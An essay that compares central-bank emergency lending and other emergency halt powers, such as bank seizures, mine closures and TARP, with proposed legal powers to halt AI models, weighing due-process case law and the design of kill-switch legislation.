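# Emergency lending and emergency halts as precedents for a power to stop AI systems

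## What emergency lending and emergency halts do

In emergency lending, a central bank makes loans in a crisis to firms that cannot borrow elsewhere on reasonable terms. An emergency halt is a government order that takes effect at once and makes a firm stop or restrict an activity. Officials use both powers when waiting would do damage, so they decide on incomplete information and explain much of the decision later. Central banks have worked this way since the nineteenth century, and some people who want governments to be able to intervene quickly in AI have taken their lending as a model. The comparison may be poor, because a bank asks for an emergency loan, while an AI company would usually fight a halt. In June 2026, such an order took two models made by the AI company Anthropic offline.

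### Lending in a panic

A bank owes its depositors money on demand, but most of its assets are loans and bonds that it cannot quickly turn into cash. If enough depositors ask for their money at once, even a bank whose assets exceed its debts can run out of cash, or become insolvent by selling those assets at low prices. A central bank can interrupt this by lending the bank cash, a role economists call the lender of last resort.

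The classic rule for emergency lending comes from the English journalist Walter Bagehot, in *Lombard Street*, his 1873 book on the London money market. He told the Bank of England to lend in a panic on all good security, as largely as the public asked, and at a very high rate of interest. The Bank had to lend freely because news of a single refusal to a borrower with good security would cross the market within half an hour and spread the alarm. Good security protected the Bank from loss, and Bagehot wanted the Bank to judge it by what lenders accept in ordinary times, since in a panic they accept almost nothing. The high rate, "a heavy fine on unreasonable timidity", would deter people who wanted cash only as a precaution. Tucker (2024), restating the rule, adds that the borrowers should be sound firms. Bagehot was partly describing what the Bank already did. Bignon, Flandreau and Ugolini,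 in *Bagehot for beginners*, found that the Bank had gradually come to lend freely against good collateral after 1847.

The Bank of England had little authority for its emergency lending. Bagehot pointed out that Parliament had never assigned it this duty and that some of its own directors denied the duty existed. When the firm of Overend, Gurney failed in May 1866, the Bank had about £5.8 million in its banking reserve, and it advanced £13 million of new money over the next few days. Borrowers asked the government to let the Bank issue more notes than the law allowed, but the Bank lent without waiting for the answer. In September, its Governor told the shareholders that it had lent half its reserves before "the Chancellor of the Exchequer was perhaps out of his bed".

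In the United States, Congress put the equivalent power in statute in July 1932, when it added section 13(3) to the Federal Reserve Act. By then thousands of banks had failed and many of the survivors had become wary of lending, according to Wheelock's *Emergency Lending to Nonbank Borrowers*. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, revived the provision in the financial crisis of 2007–2009 to lend to financial firms other than banks. It had not done so since the 1930s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve* (2020). Congress then narrowed the power in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The Federal Reserve could previously lend to an "individual, partnership, or corporation", but the new wording limits it to participants in a programme "with broad-based eligibility", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve Issues Final Rule on Emergency Lending*.

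### One programme from start to finish

The Bank Term Funding Program of March 2023 shows the procedure at its fastest, because the Federal Reserve had one weekend to act. On Thursday, March 9, depositors pulled $42 billion out of Silicon Valley Bank. The next morning the bank told regulators that it could not meet roughly $100 billion of further withdrawals due that day, and California's banking regulator closed it. New York's regulator closed Signature Bank on Sunday. Arseneau, Klee and colleagues (2025) estimate in *The Federal Reserve's Response to the 2023 Banking Turmoil* that up to $1.85 trillion of uninsured deposits were at risk in other small and mid-sized banks.

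Under section 13(3), the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors must first find that circumstances are "unusual and exigent", and at least five members must vote for the programme. In a memorandum dated Sunday, March 12, 2023, staff justified the finding on the grounds that the run had spread from one bank to another and similar banks were losing deposits fast, according to GAO's *Preliminary Review of Agency Actions Related to March 2023 Bank Failures* (2023). The Board made the finding unanimously, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Term Funding Program (BTFP) and Other Federal Reserve Support*, and the Treasury Secretary gave the consent that the law has required since 2010.

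The Federal Reserve must also have evidence that borrowers cannot get adequate credit from other banks. In the memorandum, staff addressed this requirement by arguing from the state of the whole market. Several sizeable banks were facing runs that could make them fail. Silicon Valley Bank had set off its own panic by trying to raise capital in the ordinary way, so another bank that tried the same might only spread the panic.

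The programme required collateral, which is property that a lender can keep if the borrower does not repay. It accepted US Treasury bonds and securities from government-backed housing agencies, provided that the bank had owned them on March 12. It counted them at face value, so a bank could borrow $100 against a $100 bond that would have sold for $85. If the collateral fell short, the Federal Reserve could claim the bank's other assets. The Treasury also put up $25 billion against losses.

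In 2010 Congress ruled out any programme meant to rescue a single company, so the Federal Reserve opened this one to every federally insured bank, savings association and credit union in sound condition, and to US branches of foreign banks on the same terms. Congress also barred insolvent borrowers, but defined insolvency narrowly, as being in bankruptcy or a similar formal proceeding. The Federal Reserve went further and required borrowers to qualify for its ordinary short-term loans, which generally means having adequate capital.

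Applying was easy for the bank itself. An authorised person sent a standard email to the regional Reserve Bank and pledged the securities, and the money normally arrived the same day. Arseneau and colleagues report that a bank with its papers and collateral already in place could have the money in 15 minutes. Officials also encouraged banks to apply. In a briefing on March 15, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision told banks that examiners would regard borrowing as prudent and that it carried no stigma (Snodgrass, O'Mara and colleagues, 2023, *The Bank Term Funding Program*).

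The law requires the Board to report to two committees of Congress within seven days on its justification, the recipients, the amounts and terms, and the expected cost to taxpayers. It must then send an update every 30 days while any loan is outstanding. The Federal Reserve filed its first report on March 16, four days after authorising the programme, and 25 updates followed, the last in April 2025. Congress's auditors may study any such programme. The public did not learn the borrowers' names until March 2025.

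In all, 1,804 institutions took out 9,812 loans worth $760 billion. That total overstates the programme's size because the average borrower refinanced four times. Outstanding loans peaked at $168 billion in February 2024. The borrowers repaid everything. The Federal Reserve's *Periodic Report* (2025) lists $9.04 billion in revenue from the programme and no losses.

The speed of the lending matched Bagehot's advice, but the terms perhaps did not. The bonds had lost value mainly because interest rates had risen, so calming the market would not have restored their price. Lending at face value therefore went beyond his advice to ignore the effects of panic. The rate was not very high either. The Federal Reserve set it a tenth of a percentage point above a market forecast of its own policy rate, and staff considered this a penalty because it exceeded what banks were paying on the deposits at risk.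 By late 2023 the rate had fallen below what banks earned on money they kept at the Federal Reserve, so a bank could borrow and redeposit at a profit, and some apparently did. The Board closed that gap in January 2024. Arseneau and colleagues, who work for the Federal Reserve, credit the programme with helping to avert a wider crisis, but acknowledge that its effect is hard to separate from that of a guarantee, announced the same day, for every deposit at the two failed banks.

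### What a halt of an AI system could stop

Emergency loans are all the same kind of act, even when their terms differ, but "halting an AI system" could mean at least four different things, each of which would burden different people.

An order could stop training, the stage at which a developer builds a model by running vast amounts of data through thousands of chips for weeks or months. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they could normally resume from the latest one. They would lose time, the cost of idle chips and staff, and perhaps a lead over competitors who are still training. Their customers would keep all the products they already have but wait longer for the next one.

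An order to stop internal use would apply to a model that the developer's own staff rely on for programming and research, often before anyone outside can buy it. The order would slow the developer's other work. It would also slow safety testing of the model that caused the alarm, unless the official who writes the order exempts that testing. Because the use is internal, customers might notice nothing for months, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the developer had complied.

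The effects of an order to stop a model depend heavily on whether it comes before or after public release. If it comes before, the developer loses hoped-for sales and customers lose an improvement they have not yet seen. If it comes after, revenue from the model stops that day, and businesses that built products on it have to switch to another model, retest everything, or close their own services in the meantime. Some developers also publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so that anyone can copy and run it. An order to the developer after that does not stop people from running the copies.

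Finally, an official could leave the model running and cut off some of its users, such as customers in certain countries or those who have not proved their identity. The developer keeps most of its income, and the excluded users bear most of the loss. A developer that cannot tell its users apart at short notice may have to shut out everybody to comply.

Members of Congress have begun to write such powers into bills. Under a proposal of July 2026, the Department of Homeland Security could intervene in a "loss-of-control scenario", meaning that a model has carried out a risky action its developer did not intend (Rozen, *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*, 2026). Developers of the most powerful systems would also have to keep the technical means to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down" (Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI*,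 2026). That requirement has a parallel in the lending programme, where banks that had done the paperwork in advance got their money fastest. It would also give officials a milder option than a complete shutdown, which would matter if the evidence were thin.

### Which powers to compare, and how officials answer for them

Anyone drafting a halt power has to ask which existing emergency powers are similar enough to guide its design. Lending is one candidate, but four other powers restrict firms, as a halt would. In a bank closure, the authorities take a failing bank from its owners and hand it to a receiver, the official body that pays its depositors and creditors. With a cease-and-desist order, a regulator tells a firm to stop an unlawful or unsafe practice. In a trading suspension, a securities regulator temporarily stops investors from trading a company's shares. With a clinical hold, a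 drug regulator prevents a company from starting or continuing a trial of a medicine in people.

These powers differ most in when the official has to answer for using them, and to whom. Before acting, the official may have to make a finding, obtain a vote, meet a standard of evidence, or hold a prior hearing, where the firm can respond before the order takes effect. Later checks include a report to the legislature, a post-order hearing for the firm, and judicial review, in which a court examines whether the order was lawful.

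Emergency lending is often described as acting first and accounting later, which fairly describes what the Bank of England did in 1866. It is only half true of the Federal Reserve in 2023, when the finding, the vote and the rules on collateral all came before the first loan. The Board could complete these steps in a weekend because officials could settle all of them among themselves and nobody outside government had a right to be heard.

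A prior hearing for an AI developer would take longer, since the developer needs notice of the case against it and time to reply, and the system may keep running in the meantime. This could lead to a late halt, one that comes after the harm or too late to prevent most of it. If the hearing is held afterwards and the official has made a mistaken halt, stopping something that would have caused no serious harm, the developer and its customers bear the losses until somebody reviews the decision.

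How much a later review helps the firm also depends on what the reviewer can do. The Federal Reserve's seven-day report goes to congressional committees, which can criticise the Board or try to change the law, but a bank that has its loan keeps it in the meantime. Under a similar rule, an official who halted a model would report the reasons to Congress, but the model would stay halted, so the developer would need a hearing or a court that can lift the order.

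## Who wants the power used, and who objects

A bank that has taken an emergency loan has no reason to ask a court to cancel it, but a developer whose model is under a halt order would want a court to cancel the order, probably on the first day. Anyone borrowing rules from an existing power therefore needs to know who wants officials to use it and who loses when they do. A drafter can test a precedent by looking at whether the firm consents, who bears the cost, what the firm has reason to tell officials, and how officials are most likely to misuse the power.

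### Four tests for a precedent

Each bank could choose whether to borrow from the emergency lending programme the Federal Reserve opened in March 2023, and how much. That choice was a check on the officials, because few banks would have applied if the terms had been poor. A firm cannot refuse an order to halt, so that check is missing and someone else has to judge whether the halt does more good than harm.

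The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. In client politics, a few people gain and many lose a little each, so those who gain lobby hard and those who lose hardly notice. In entrepreneurial politics, many gain a little and a few lose a lot. Those few have every reason to fight, so the policy usually needs a determined champion to get through. In interest-group politics, small groups on both sides fight each other. In majoritarian politics, nearly everyone both gains and loses, and general opinion tends to decide.

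An emergency loan to a particular firm looks most like client politics. The borrower gains a great deal, taxpayers each carry a small risk, and competitors that managed their money better lose an advantage. The law professors Posner and Vermeule, in *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State*, similarly describe the 2008 financial rescue as a transfer from taxpayers to people with interests in the institutions that held mortgage-related assets. A defender of the rescue would answer that everyone gains when lending stops a panic. Taxpayers who object can rarely sue. To have standing, the right to bring a case in US federal court, they must show a concrete injury of their own, and a tiny share of a possible loss generally does not count. That leaves legislatures and auditors to control the lender.

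Halting an AI model fits the pattern of entrepreneurial politics. Millions of people may become slightly safer, but few of them will ever know it. One firm loses revenue every day, has standing to sue, and can afford good lawyers. Its business customers may join it. If a rival would pick up those customers, the dispute could turn into interest-group politics, with one company urging the regulator on and another suing it. In all of these cases, the official can expect someone to challenge the order. The greater worry is that the people the halt protects are not organised, while its opponents are.

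A lender can also get information more easily than an official who is considering a halt. The lender can refuse any firm that will not show its accounts, so a firm that wants the money has to reveal what it owns. The official has nothing to offer in exchange, and the developer, which knows more about its model than anyone else, could lose its product by being candid. Long before an emergency, staff may prefer not to run a test, or not to record its result, if a worrying result could support an order. The difference is one of degree, since a weak bank may also hide losses for fear of being refused, and a developer may volunteer evidence that a danger is small. Still, a halt power probably needs duties to report and to admit inspectors, whereas a lender can get much of the same information by making it a condition of the loan.

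A lender is most likely to misuse its power by lending too much or lending to favourites. Firms that expect a rescue also take bigger risks, a problem economists call moral hazard. In December 2008, after Congress failed to pass a bill to support the carmakers, the Treasury rescued them with money from a law written for financial institutions. Posner and Vermeule consider this lawful, because the statute defined a financial institution very broadly and the carmakers had large lending businesses. The rescue still shows how far an official with money to spend can stretch a broad definition.

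An official with a halt power could use it against a company the government dislikes. The official might also leave a powerful company alone despite having grounds to act, which regulators call forbearance. A hearing or a court can protect a company from an unfair halt, but neither helps much with forbearance, because there is no order to review. A law that guards only against unfair halts may encourage forbearance, since each safeguard gives a hesitant official another reason to wait.

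### When the firm does not want the money

Emergency support is sometimes less voluntary than it was in 2023. On October 3, 2008, Congress created the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), with up to $700 billion to spend. Ten days later, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson met the heads of nine large US banks. He wanted the banks to sell the government preferred shares, which pay a set dividend and normally carry no vote. This was a share purchase, not a loan, but it served the same purpose as emergency lending.

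Talking points that officials had prepared for the meeting left the bankers little choice. Opting out was not "tenable", and any chief executive who disliked the idea should know that "your regulator will require it in any circumstance", according to CNN's *Treasury pressed banks to take bailout* (2009). The offer came with a government guarantee of the banks' debts, and the notes continued, "Your firms need to agree to both" (Reason's *Paulson/Bernanke to Banks*). Each banker received a one-page form on which somebody had written the bank's name and the amount by hand. The next day the Treasury, Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Joint statement* (2008) announced a "voluntary" programme that nine institutions had already agreed to join. (The FDIC is the federal deposit insurer.)

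Richard Kovacevich, the chairman of Wells Fargo, objected. Two days after the meeting, a reporter told public radio that Kovacevich had argued his bank did not need the capital and was about to raise its own because it was taking over its rival Wachovia (WVIA (2008)). He later complained that he had exactly one hour to accept $25 billion, according to Fortune's *Riders on the storm* (2012). In a speech at Stanford, he said that when he began to refuse, Paulson told him the bank's primary regulator was in the room and would declare the bank short of capital on Monday morning if it turned the money down (Future of Capitalism's *Kovacevich TARP story* (2012)). His account is one-sided and came years after the event, and the talking points record only what officials planned to say, but the two are consistent.

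Whether Wells Fargo needed the money is less clear. A month after the meeting, its regional banking president told the Senate that the programme was "a positive step" and that the bank would use the funds for extra lending (Campbell 2008, *Testimony of Jon Campbell*). Nine large institutions repaid the Treasury in June 2009, and regulators considered those still in the programme, including Wells Fargo, to be weaker, according to *Exiting TARP Repayments by the Largest Financial Institutions*, a report by the programme's special inspector general (SIGTARP). By then Wells Fargo had absorbed Wachovia, so that judgement does not settle whether it needed the money the previous October.

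On paper, all nine banks had consented, so there was no order for a bank to appeal against, and no official had to prove that Wells Fargo was short of capital. A regulator with the power to halt an AI model could similarly telephone the developer and ask for a pause, and the developer may agree to avoid something worse. A court would then have no order to examine, and customers would have no statement of reasons. A law could reduce this risk by entitling the developer to insist on a written order and requiring officials to report the pauses they request as well as those they impose.

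### Why a bank may refuse help it needs

Paulson wanted to include strong banks because, if only weak ones took the money, investors could tell which banks were weak. This problem, known as stigma, has long affected the discount window, through which the Federal Reserve makes short-term loans to banks in ordinary times and in crises. A bank in difficulty may avoid borrowing there for fear that other lenders would take it as a sign of trouble and withdraw their money. Armantier, Ghysels and colleagues (2015), in *Discount Window Stigma during the 2007–2008 Financial Crisis*, estimated that banks were willing to pay about 0.44 percentage points more in interest to avoid the discount window. The head of supervision who reassured banks in March 2023 was trying to remove the same fear.

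Stigma weakens the contrast over consent, because a firm may refuse a loan that would help both it and the public. It also complicates the remedy. In October 2008 officials tried to hide the weak banks among the strong by calling all nine healthy, but Citigroup and Bank of America soon needed billions more. SIGTARP reviewed the purchases a year later in *Emergency Capital Injections Provided to Support the Viability of Bank of America* (2009). According to the business newspaper IBJ, the audit generally found that officials had acted properly, but that they had been wrong to describe all nine as sound and had damaged the programme's credibility by doing so.

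A developer may also resist even a short pause that would cost it little in lost sales, because customers who hear that a regulator has stopped one of its models may conclude that everything it makes is dangerous. An official could make that conclusion less likely by pausing every comparable model at once, much as Paulson put money into every large bank. But this would cost the developer of a safe model more than Paulson's approach cost a strong bank. A bank that takes capital it does not need has to pay dividends on it and perhaps accept some conditions, whereas the developer would lose its revenue for as long as the pause lasted, and its customers could not switch to a comparable model.

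### When a refusal to lend closes a firm

In September 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers was running out of cash, and the Federal Reserve declined to lend it enough to stay in business. Lehman filed for bankruptcy on September 15. The next day the Federal Reserve announced a loan of up to $85 billion to the insurer AIG, on harsh terms. AIG had to pay interest at 8.5 percentage points above the rate at which banks lend to each other, pledge all its assets, give up 79.9 percent of its stock to a trust for the Treasury's benefit, and accept a new chief executive. Posner and Vermeule regard the deal as a purchase in the form of a loan. They think the statute probably did not authorise it, but that a court might have deferred to the Federal Reserve's reading. AIG shareholders sued over the terms, but an appeals court held that they lacked standing.

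The Federal Reserve's refusal to lend to Lehman had much the same effect as a closure. The losses fell heavily on identifiable people, including the firm's shareholders, creditors and staff. But section 13(3) allows the Federal Reserve to lend and does not require it to, so Lehman had no order to challenge and no hearing at which to contest the evidence. Officials later said that Lehman lacked adequate collateral, but the economist Laurence Ball, who reconstructed its finances, disputes this. A formal closure would at least have required officials to state their grounds at the time.

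The four tests must therefore apply to the effect of a decision, whatever its legal form. If developers needed official approval before releasing a model, a regulator could keep it off the market by not answering. If they depended on the government for computing power or a security clearance, officials could stop them by withdrawing it. Careful hearings under a halt law would do little for a developer if the same officials could reach the same result through an unreviewed refusal.

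### The argument that every emergency works the same way

Posner and Vermeule would doubt that the difference between lending and halting matters much. They compare the US responses to the September 11, 2001 attacks and the 2008 financial crisis and find the same sequence in both. The executive acts at once, often on a strained reading of an old statute. It then asks Congress for more power and gets most of what it wants. Courts review its actions later and defer to it. Some of their examples are halts. The Bush administration shut down air travel after the attacks, and in 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt closed the country's banks for several days under the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, which Congress had passed for other purposes.

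They trace the pattern to the limits of each institution. Before a crisis, legislators have little motive to write good emergency rules, because no organised group is pressing for them. Once a crisis begins, legislators act too slowly to manage it and are too afraid of blame to stand in the way. The House of Representatives rejected the 2008 rescue bill by 228 votes to 205, and the stock market fell sharply. Four days later the House passed a revised version, which gave the Treasury powers it had not asked for, such as regulating executives' pay.

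Judges have to wait for somebody to sue, and by the time they rule, an emergency measure has usually worked or failed. They also know less than officials about technical matters and do not want to be responsible for blocking an urgent programme. Posner and Vermeule borrow the term "grey hole" for the result, where judicial review is available but so lenient that it hardly constrains anyone.

The detention cases that followed the 2001 attacks are their best evidence that a right to sue may achieve little. A detainee suffers a more concentrated harm than any company, yet the Supreme Court did not rule on the merits of the president's counterterrorism powers until 2004. It decided against the government in 2006 and 2008, but neither decision ordered anyone's release. These cases suggest that an AI developer could have perfect standing to sue and still find judges unwilling to question an official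 who called its model a threat.

Legislative oversight looks no stronger in their account. The 2008 law created a supervisory board of five officials, including the Treasury Secretary it was meant to supervise. Congress could block the second half of the $700 billion only by passing a resolution that the president could veto, and the Senate rejected one 52 to 42. A separate congressional panel could gather information and publish reports but could not stop a payment.

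In *What Legal Authority Does the Fed Need During a Financial Crisis?*, Posner argues that the authorities repeatedly acted without legal authorisation in 2007–2008, and that Congress should have responded by strengthening their powers but instead weakened them in the Dodd-Frank Act. He thinks crisis lenders also need power to compel firms, since one that refuses help or holds out for better terms can endanger the rest. If he is right, consent is a poor way to distinguish the power to lend from the power to halt, because a well-designed lender would also have coercive powers.

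Philip Wallach, a political scientist who wrote a book on the 2008 response, accepts that officials improvised and that the public tends to forgive improvisation when it works. But in Law & Liberty's *The Adhoc-racy and the Rule of Law in the 2008 Financial Crisis*, he faults them for never settling on clear principles, which was easier to excuse in the first weeks than later. In a passage quoted in New Rambler Review's *Crisis Lawyering*, he also points out that their improvising did not produce a leader who claimed to speak for the whole people. The executive may have to act first in a crisis and still be bound by legal limits for the rest of it.

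A court that rules late can also do more about a halt than about an emergency loan. Once a central bank has lent the money and the panic has ended, a judge can change very little. A halt causes losses every day it lasts, so a ruling in the third week can still spare the firm further losses. Emergency finance also depends on finality, whereas nobody needs to be assured that a halt will be permanent. Posner and Vermeule point out that if courts could seriously review the Treasury's purchases, sellers would worry that a judge might reverse them, and the programme would suffer. That may be why the 2008 law barred injunctions (court orders to do or stop doing something) against some of the Treasury's main actions, while apparently still allowing review afterwards.

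Posner and Vermeule's evidence from finance also includes few firms with a reason to fight. When they wrote, in 2009, the courts had not yet become involved in the financial crisis, as one would expect when most firms were receiving money. The detention cases are more troubling for a developer, but they concerned people whom the government held as enemies in a war. How courts treat a halt may therefore depend largely on whether judges see it as a national security decision or as ordinary business regulation. Posner and Vermeule warn that it is dangerous to generalise from two crises. They seem right about who will act first, but they give much weaker grounds for denying a halted firm a prompt way to challenge the order.

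### What a halt law can take from lending

Some of the lender's procedure would work well for AI. The Federal Reserve could justify its 2023 programme within a weekend because its staff already supervised banks and understood their balance sheets. An AI regulator would likewise need staff who had tested frontier models (the most capable ones) before the emergency and knew how the models normally behaved. A body that Congress set up during a crisis would have to rely on whatever the developer chose to tell it.

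The voted finding is also worth copying because it forces officials to write down what they believe and makes it harder for one person to act from spite. Gordon and Muller propose a stronger version for finance, in which the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC would all have to agree before anyone could draw on a $1 trillion emergency fund. A halt law could require a similar "triple key". But a powerful developer would then need to win over only one of the three to prevent an order, so the rule would lead to fewer mistaken halts but more late ones. Separate agencies are also not always independent in practice. Posner and Vermeule note that in 2008 the Federal Reserve's chairman worked closely with the Treasury Secretary.

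Quick reports might work better for halts than for emergency lending. Posner and Vermeule complain that emergency statutes produce huge documents that hardly anyone reads. The 2008 law, for instance, required Congress's auditors to report every 60 days, and their work included an account of the share purchases with dates (GAO). A halted developer would read every line of a report on its own model and look for mistakes. For that scrutiny to be useful, the report has to reach the developer as well as Congress and include enough of the evidence for the developer to respond.

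Other parts of the lending model would do harm in a halt law. Lending programmes must be open to a broad class of firms, which makes favouritism harder, but copying that rule would force officials to stop safe models along with the dangerous one. They could instead define the danger in general terms and apply the same definition to every developer. Keeping the affected firm's name secret for two years, as the Federal Reserve did with its borrowers, would also be a mistake. Lenders keep names secret to limit stigma, but customers of a halted model need to know at once why it was stopped.

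A mistaken halt is also harder to correct than a mistaken loan. When a central bank lends to a firm that did not need the money, it usually gets the money back with interest, as happened with the 2023 programme. A regulator that halts a harmless model can lift the order, but the developer does not recover the lost sales unless the law provides compensation, and customers who switched to a competitor may not return.

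## When government may stop a firm before hearing it

A developer that could lose money to a mistaken halt will want to be heard first. Under the US Constitution, an official needs legal authority to order a halt and must also respect due process. The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law, and the Fourteenth Amendment puts the same limit on states and cities. Companies count as persons for this purpose. Due process normally means notice of the government's case and some chance to answer it before the loss, but for more than a century courts have let officials act first in emergencies.

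### The need for a statute

In April 1952, during the Korean War, the country's steelworkers were about to strike. President Harry Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to seize and run most of the steel mills because he believed a stoppage would endanger national defence. The order was not based on any specific statute, according to the summary that opens the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Youngstown Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). The companies sued. A district court told Sawyer to stop, but an appeals court suspended that ruling, so the government still had the mills when the Supreme Court took the case. On June 2, 55 days after the seizure, the justices ruled against Truman by six votes to three, according to Annenberg Classroom.

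Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that a president's power to give such an order must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that Truman could point to neither. Within the majority, only Black and William Douglas insisted on specific authority, according to an encyclopedia article on the case. Later courts have mostly followed a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who thought a president's power was greatest with Congress's approval, uncertain when Congress had been silent, and weakest against its wishes. In 1947, Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes and had decided against it.

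An official who wants to halt an AI model therefore needs a statute that covers the case, or must make a risky argument from the president's own powers. The strained readings of old statutes that Posner and Vermeule described have become harder to defend since *Loper Bright* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means rather than defer to an agency's reasonable reading.

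### Four halts without a prior hearing

According to Casebriefs' summary, Chicago's food inspectors demanded in 1906 that a cold storage company hand over 47 barrels of poultry they considered rotten. The company refused and asked a court to stop them, complaining that they would let nothing in or out of its warehouse until it gave way. It argued that the poultry would keep for three months in storage, so there was time for a hearing. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. City of Chicago* (1908), the U.S. Supreme Court left the legislature to decide whether to require a hearing first, and held that the city could destroy bad food without one. LSU Law's *The Classic Case of Destruction of Bad Food without a Hearing* explains that the owner could sue afterwards and that the inspectors' finding would not bind the court. To avoid paying, the inspectors would have to persuade a jury that the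 food had been bad.

The leading bank case began on May 20, 1946, when a federal regulator put a conservator (a temporary manager) in charge of the Long Beach Federal Savings and Loan Association without notice or a hearing. The regulator alleged unsafe management, false records and the use of the association for its officers' personal gain. Shareholders sued on the association's behalf and won a ruling that the law authorizing the takeover was unconstitutional. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Fahey v. Mallonee* (1947). Justice Jackson called seizing an institution before a hearing "a drastic procedure", but accepted it because a bank cannot keep its credit while officials publicly investigate it. The association was entitled to a hearing afterwards and had asked for one, but its shareholders then obtained an injunction that prevented it. Jackson added that the decision did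 not rule out remedies against officials who destroy an institution's credit "maliciously, wantonly, and without cause".

In *Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry* (1950), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had arranged eleven seizures of a food supplement called Nutrilite because it believed that a booklet sold with the product misled buyers. Nobody had found the supplement dangerous. The company objected that the agency had made its preliminary finding without hearing from it, and that so many seizures at once could ruin the business before any trial. The Supreme Court held that a hearing at some stage was enough where only property was at stake, and the company could defend its labelling in the court case that followed each seizure.

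*Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) concerned a power much closer to an AI halt. Under a 1977 law, federal officials had to stop a surface mine at once if an inspection found a violation that created "an immediate danger to the health or safety of the public" or threatened significant, imminent environmental harm. The operator could immediately ask for temporary relief, the government had to answer within five days, and the operator could challenge a refusal in court. A lower court had struck down the power because it thought the grounds too subjective, but the Supreme Court found them specific enough. Mine operators also had evidence of mistaken closures, but the justices said that some errors occur in any regulatory programme and that the issue was whether the procedure could deal with them fairly.

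The Court drew several of these conditions together in *Fuentes v. Shevin* (1972), a case about repossessing household goods. Looking back at its earlier decisions, it said that officials had acted without a prior hearing only where:

- the seizure was directly necessary to protect an important public interest;
- there was a special need for very prompt action; and
- a government official, applying a narrowly drawn statute, had decided that the particular seizure was justified.

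All four cases above also gave the owner a later hearing of some kind. *Ewing* fits the second condition poorly because misleading booklets are hardly an emergency. A government lawyer defending an AI halt would certainly cite it, but a drafter would be unwise to depend on it, given how judges have since treated weak claims of urgency.

Governments need to act quickly against banks and mines for different reasons. Warning a bank that it may be closed could start the run that the closure is meant to manage. Warning a mine's operator does no harm in itself, but an unstable dam may collapse during a hearing. Most AI halts would be like halting a mine. If a model is helping people attack hospitals' computers, for instance, the attacks would continue during a hearing, but telling the developer about them would not make them worse and might get them stopped sooner. The bank argument would apply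 in a few cases, such as when officials had reason to think a developer would publish a model's weights before an order arrived.

*Fahey* is also a weaker precedent for AI because the law behind it gave few standards for appointing a conservator. The Court tolerated this partly because supervisors had dealt with unsound banks for generations and had settled practices. AI regulators have no comparable history. The Supreme Court rarely strikes down a statute for setting too few standards, and it again applied a lenient test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), which upheld a telephone subsidy programme. Still, if an AI law named the dangers that justify a halt, as the mining law did, judges could check an official's order against them.

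### Weighing the interests

Courts decide how much process a person is due using a balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). The government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits, and he argued that it should have held an oral hearing first. The Supreme Court told judges to weigh the private interest at stake; the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure and how far extra procedure would reduce it; and the public interest, including the cost and delay of the extra procedure. Eldridge lost because the decision to stop benefits depended mostly on medical reports, he had a chance to reply in writing before the payments stopped, and he could have a full hearing later.

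A developer's private interest is large, because a halt reduces its revenue and damages its reputation. Its customers may lose nearly as much, but their constitutional claim is much weaker. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the Supreme Court held that nursing home residents had no right to a hearing before the government withdrew the home's funding approval, even though they might have to move, because the action against the home affected them only indirectly. A court would probably treat a business that had built its services on a halted model the same way, so the halt law itself would have to provide any hearing for customers.

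The risk of a mistake depends on the kind of evidence. If officials have records of a model carrying out an attack, the developer may have little to add. If they have inferred from a laboratory test that the model could carry out an attack, the developer may be able to show that the test used a version without its normal safeguards, or that the model's seemingly dangerous answer was wrong. A short conversation could correct such errors.

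The public interest in speed depends on what the order would stop. The government has its best case for acting first when a model already in use is causing serious harm. If training has weeks to run and the danger would arise only when the finished model is used, the government could usually give the developer several days to reply. A planned release of model weights falls in between. An order cannot recall weights once they are published, so an official might be justified in ordering a delay immediately, but the developer could then have its hearing within days.

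Even when there is no time for a full hearing, officials could telephone the developer, send it the main evidence and allow six hours for a written answer. This would catch some of the worst errors. An official who skipped this step would need to explain why the halt could not wait six hours.

### Three rulings from 2026

In three decisions in August and September 2026, federal judges considered whether to excuse the lack of a prior hearing when officials invoked national security. All three concerned the Pentagon's power to label a company a risk and cut it off from government business, rather than an order to stop selling a product to the public.

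Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors for vehicles, challenged its place on the Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies". The D.C. Circuit ruled in its favour on August 18 in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (2026). This was the first ruling that companies are due constitutional process before such a listing becomes final, according to *James Tysse Named Litigator of the Week by The American Lawyer* (2026), a notice from Hesai's own law firm, Akin. The Pentagon had to give Hesai notice, show it the unclassified evidence and let it respond, and could not excuse its failure to do so by arguing that a response would have made no difference. But the judges cited national security and foreign policy in leaving Hesai on the list while the Pentagon repeated the process, according to Guancha's *一审判决被推翻！禾赛科技告赢美国国防部* (2026).

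The other two decisions came from a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The company had refused to let the military use its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do business with the company. In March, the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, so Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

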